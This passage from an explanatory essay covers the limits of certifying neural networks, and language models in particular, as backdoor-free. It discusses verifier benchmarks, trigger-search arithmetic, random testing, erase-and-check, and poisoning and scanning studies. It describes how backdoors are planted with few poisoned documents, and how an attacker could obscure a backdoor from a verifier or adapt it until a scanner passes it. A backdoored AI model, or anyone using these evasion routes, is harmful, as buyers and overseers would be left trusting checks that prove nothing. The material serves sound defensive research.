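ReluSplitter makes networks harder to verify in this way without changing what they compute. On a benchmark of 220 properties that mixes original and altered networks, none with more than 625,000 parameters, α,β-CROWN settled 77.7% of the properties, PyRAT 35.0% and nnenum 10.9%. An attacker could use the same method to make a verifier return "unknown" for a backdoored network, and a buyer who treats "unknown" as acceptable would learn nothing from the verifier.

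**Depth.** The bounds also get looser with each layer. If every layer made them 1.5 times too wide, they would be about 8 times too wide after five layers and about 2,200 times too wide after 19. The larger network for photographs with 100 labels has 19 convolutional layers. Case splitting and better choices of lines reduce but do not eliminate this growth.

### Networks that control a machine

A network in a control loop has a similar problem even if it is shallow, because its output affects its next input. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 benchmarks in which a network controls a simulated car, aircraft, pendulum or other machine. The verifier has to enclose every path the machine can take from a set of starting states. No controller has more than a thousand units, five hidden layers or 12 inputs, and the inputs are quantities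 such as speed and distance, not camera images.

In the cruise control benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 units controls a car following another car that suddenly slows down. All four tools proved that the cars stay a safe distance apart for five seconds, each in at most 3.2 seconds of computing time.

Longer tasks are harder to verify. A network that balances a pole on a cart acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering ten seconds has to follow 500 passes through the network. Only CORA completed this proof, after reducing the range of each of the four starting values to 40% of its original width, which leaves about 2.6% of the original set of starting states. Nobody has solved the spacecraft docking benchmark, whose controller has only two hidden layers of 256 units. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the benchmark's safety condition, which is not linear in the spacecraft's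 position and velocity.

The tools differ widely on the same problem. CORA proved a quadrotor controller correct in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and cut the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking six of the starting ranges by a factor of 100.

One benchmark isolates the effect of training by comparing two networks of the same size that steer a robot around an obstacle to a goal. One was trained in the standard way, and the other was trained to tolerate uncertainty about the robot's position.

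| Tool | Standard training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 seconds | 22 seconds |
| JuliaReach | not proved | 7.6 seconds |

This supports the advice to ask a supplier for a network trained to be easy to verify. For CORA, the training method made about a 180-fold difference with no change in network size.

The tools returned nearly the same verdicts in 2026 as in 2025 on these 12 benchmarks, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them. The proofs also depend on how the tools model the controller's timing. Three tools proved a pendulum controller correct, assuming that it acts every 0.05 seconds. The tool immrax assumes that the same network acts continuously, and the controller fails under that assumption.

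### From one image to every trigger

A trigger certificate for a large image classifier would need far more than one robustness proof. A 3 × 3 patch fits on a 224 × 224 photograph in 49,284 positions, and in colour it has 27 free values instead of the nine in greyscale. Ruling out such a patch as a trigger takes at least one analysis per position. At 20 minutes each, the average time limit for a VGG-16 property, checking every position on a single photograph would take almost two years on one machine.

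The statistical test of Pham and Sun multiplies this by the number of images and labels. With θ = 0.9 and five images per draw, it needs at least 95 draws for each target label, and VGG-16 has 1,000 labels. The minimum is

49,284 × 95 × 1,000 ≈ 4.7 billion analyses.

At one second each, the analyses would take 148 years on one machine. They are independent, so a thousand machines could finish them in about 54 days.

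A suitable network would need far fewer analyses. If an image keeps its correct label for every patch at a position, one analysis excludes all the wrong labels together. This lowers the minimum to 4.7 million analyses, or 54 days on one machine. Checking every position is therefore feasible for small patches, but it is harder to obtain a large network whose bounds are tight enough to settle a position with one analysis when the patch can take any colour.

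### Triggers made of words

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives

100,000⁵ = 10²⁵

possible triggers of five tokens. Testing a million of them per second on a single prompt would take about 300 billion years. Each phrase could also appear anywhere in the prompt, and the attacker need not stop at five tokens.

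A verifier could enclose all possible phrases in one set instead of trying them one at a time, as it does with patches. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. If the list has 4,096 numbers, five unknown tokens give 20,480 free values. A box large enough to hold every token's embedding would also contain a vast number of points that correspond to no token. The verifier would have to bound the network's behaviour at all of these points, and even a harmless network may well produce harmful outputs at some of them.

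Transformers also contain operations that are hard to bound. Their attention layers multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. If x and y each lie between 0 and 1, the tightest linear bounds on the product xy at x = y = 0.5 are 0 and 0.5, although the true value is 0.25. This looseness arises in every attention layer. A model also runs about 500 times to write a 500-token answer, and each new token becomes part of the next input. A proof about the whole answer therefore resembles the cart-and-pole problem, but with a far larger network.

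The property to be proved is harder to state for a language model than for a digit classifier. "The label is 7" is a condition on the classifier's ten outputs, but nobody has a formula for "the program contains a deliberate security flaw". A proof could cover the first token of an answer or the presence of a particular string, but an attacker could choose behaviour that neither condition covers.

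Language models are also far larger. Kimi K2, whose weights Moonshot AI released in 2025, has one trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 20 million times as many as the largest networks with a patch-trigger certificate. The model uses 32 billion of its parameters for each token.

The competition's one benchmark for text avoids most of these problems by verifying only a small final part of the system. Sentence-BERT, an existing language network, turns a sentence into an embedding, which the designers reduce to 30 numbers. A classifier with about 4,000 parameters then decides, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The designers generated rewordings of each sentence and took the smallest box containing their embeddings. The verifier had to determine whether the classifier gives the correct label everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN proved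 this in 433 of the 1,080 cases and refuted it in the other 647.

These proofs do not cover the network that produces the embeddings. If that network had a backdoor, a trigger phrase could move a sentence's embedding outside the box, where the proof does not apply. A refutation also does not show that any actual sentence causes a failure, because the counterexample is a point in the box and may not match a sentence.

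### What random testing can establish

Since proofs are out of reach, a buyer might instead test a language model on many random prompts. If the model misbehaves on a share p of some population of prompts, the chance that it misbehaves on none of n prompts drawn independently from that population is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is below 5% when p is larger than about 3/n. After a million tests without a failure, the buyer can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the model misbehaves on fewer than about three in a million prompts from that population.

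This bound is correct, but it does not exclude a backdoor. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a prompt contains one particular five-token phrase, and the test prompts are 1,000 random tokens long. The phrase can start in 996 places, so the chance that a prompt contains it is about

996 × 10⁻²⁵ ≈ 10⁻²².

The test's bound of three failures in a million is correct, and the true share is far lower. But the bound applies only to prompts drawn from the test population, so an attacker who picks the prompt still succeeds every time. Testing on real prompts does not help if the attacker has chosen a phrase that people never write.

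Pham and Sun's method also relies on random sampling, but it samples only the images. For each set of images, its proof covers every patch. A statistical certificate for a language model could sample ordinary prompts in the same way, but it would still need a proof that covers every trigger phrase.

Sampling can fail badly even on networks with few inputs. SobolBox, a tool in the 2025 competition, evaluates a network at well-spread points, searches near the most extreme ones, and declares a property safe if it finds no violation. On the sentence benchmark, whose networks have 30 inputs, it declared 795 properties safe. α,β-CROWN had proved only 433 of the benchmark's properties and found counterexamples to all the others, so at least 362 of SobolBox's declarations were wrong, even though nobody had deliberately hidden the violations.

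### Proofs about small transformers

Some researchers have tried to shorten proofs by first using mechanistic interpretability, which means reverse-engineering a network's weights into an algorithm that people can understand. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained small transformers to output the largest of a few numbers and proved lower bounds on their accuracy.

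For such a small task, running the network on every input is a proof. With 64 possible numbers in each of four positions, there are 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million. Each extra position multiplies that number by 64. A shorter proof uses the structure of the weights. If the network attends mostly to the largest number and then copies it, the proof can bound how much attention the smaller numbers receive and how much they can disturb the copying, without checking every combination.

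Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on transformers trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs tended to need more understanding of the network, and a more accurate account of how it worked gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was error with no apparent structure. The weights never exactly implement the simple algorithm used to explain the network, and the proof has to assume the worst about each deviation, so the worst-case errors add up.

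Their bounds are on average accuracy over all inputs, so they can rule out only common triggers. In the example, a trigger that fixes one of the four numbers covers 1/64 of the inputs, about 1.6%, so a proof of 99% accuracy would rule out such a trigger if it always caused an error. A trigger that fixes two numbers covers only 0.024%, so ruling it out would take a proof of more than 99.976% accuracy. Ruling out a five-token trigger phrase in a language model would take an average-accuracy bound tight to about one part in 10²⁵.

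*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) later extended the approach to other small networks, which have one hidden layer and combine rearrangements of five objects. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and ran three times faster than trying every input. That saving is modest, and the task has only 14,400 inputs. Nobody has shown that the method can produce useful bounds for a general language model.

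### Removing words instead of analysing the model

Another kind of certificate does not depend on the model's size. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) protects a filter that decides whether a request is harmful. Its method, erase-and-check, deletes tokens from the prompt in many ways and runs the filter on each shortened version. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version.

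Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request. The filter examines every version of the prompt with 0 to 20 final tokens removed, and one of these is the original request. If the filter recognises that request as harmful, the method rejects the prompt. This holds even if the added tokens activate a backdoor in the filter, because the filter also examines the request without them. The guarantee therefore covers every possible added phrase of up to 20 tokens, without a search for triggers.

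The number of versions depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a prompt of 100 tokens in total, removing up to five consecutive tokens from any position gives 491 versions, counting the full prompt. If the removed tokens need not be consecutive, there are about 79 million.

The certificate covers only requests that are harmful without the trigger. A backdoor could make a model write insecure code when a harmless request contains a certain phrase. Every shortened version of that request is also harmless, so the filter has nothing to flag. Deleting tokens from all prompts as a precaution would often destroy their meaning.

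### Poisoning and scanning experiments

Planting a backdoor in a language model is much easier than proving that none exists. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included documents in which a short trigger phrase preceded meaningless text. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

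Enlarging the training set did not dilute this attack. But gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the experiment does not show that 250 documents would suffice for a subtler behaviour or a much larger model. Certificates for training limit the number of altered examples, so they would have to cover a few hundred documents. Levine and Feizi's voting method needs a lead of at least 500 votes to withstand 250 inserted documents, so the buyer would have to train at least 500 language models, each on a five-hundredth of the text.

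Scanners look for patterns that planted backdoors tend to leave. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger. In a backdoored model, the first token of the target often makes the rest unusually likely, even without the trigger. The scanner can therefore start from each token in the vocabulary, about 100,000 possibilities instead of 10²⁵, and look for a continuation to which the model assigns a suspiciously high probability. This works less well if the target is a kind of behaviour rather than a fixed text.

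*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that relies on language models' tendency to memorise poisoned examples. It prompts the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then tests pieces of those fragments for signs of a trigger in the model's attention and outputs. The scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or target, but it depends on the model leaking something about the poisoned data.

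Recovering the planted trigger can be difficult even when the target is known. In a 2023 competition, entrants received a backdoored language model and the target texts. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best entries had a recall of about 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the planted triggers. Sampling sentences similar to the known examples did about as well. Finding other phrases that produced the target texts was much easier, as with the accidental triggers in image classifiers.

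A clean scan does not prove that a model has no trigger. If one model in 100 has a backdoor and a scanner detects 90% of them, a clean scan lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.1%. This calculation assumes that the backdoor resembles those used to measure the detection rate. An attacker who has the same scanner can keep changing the backdoor until the scan comes back clean, in which case the detection rate can't be used to estimate the probability that the buyer's model has a backdoor.
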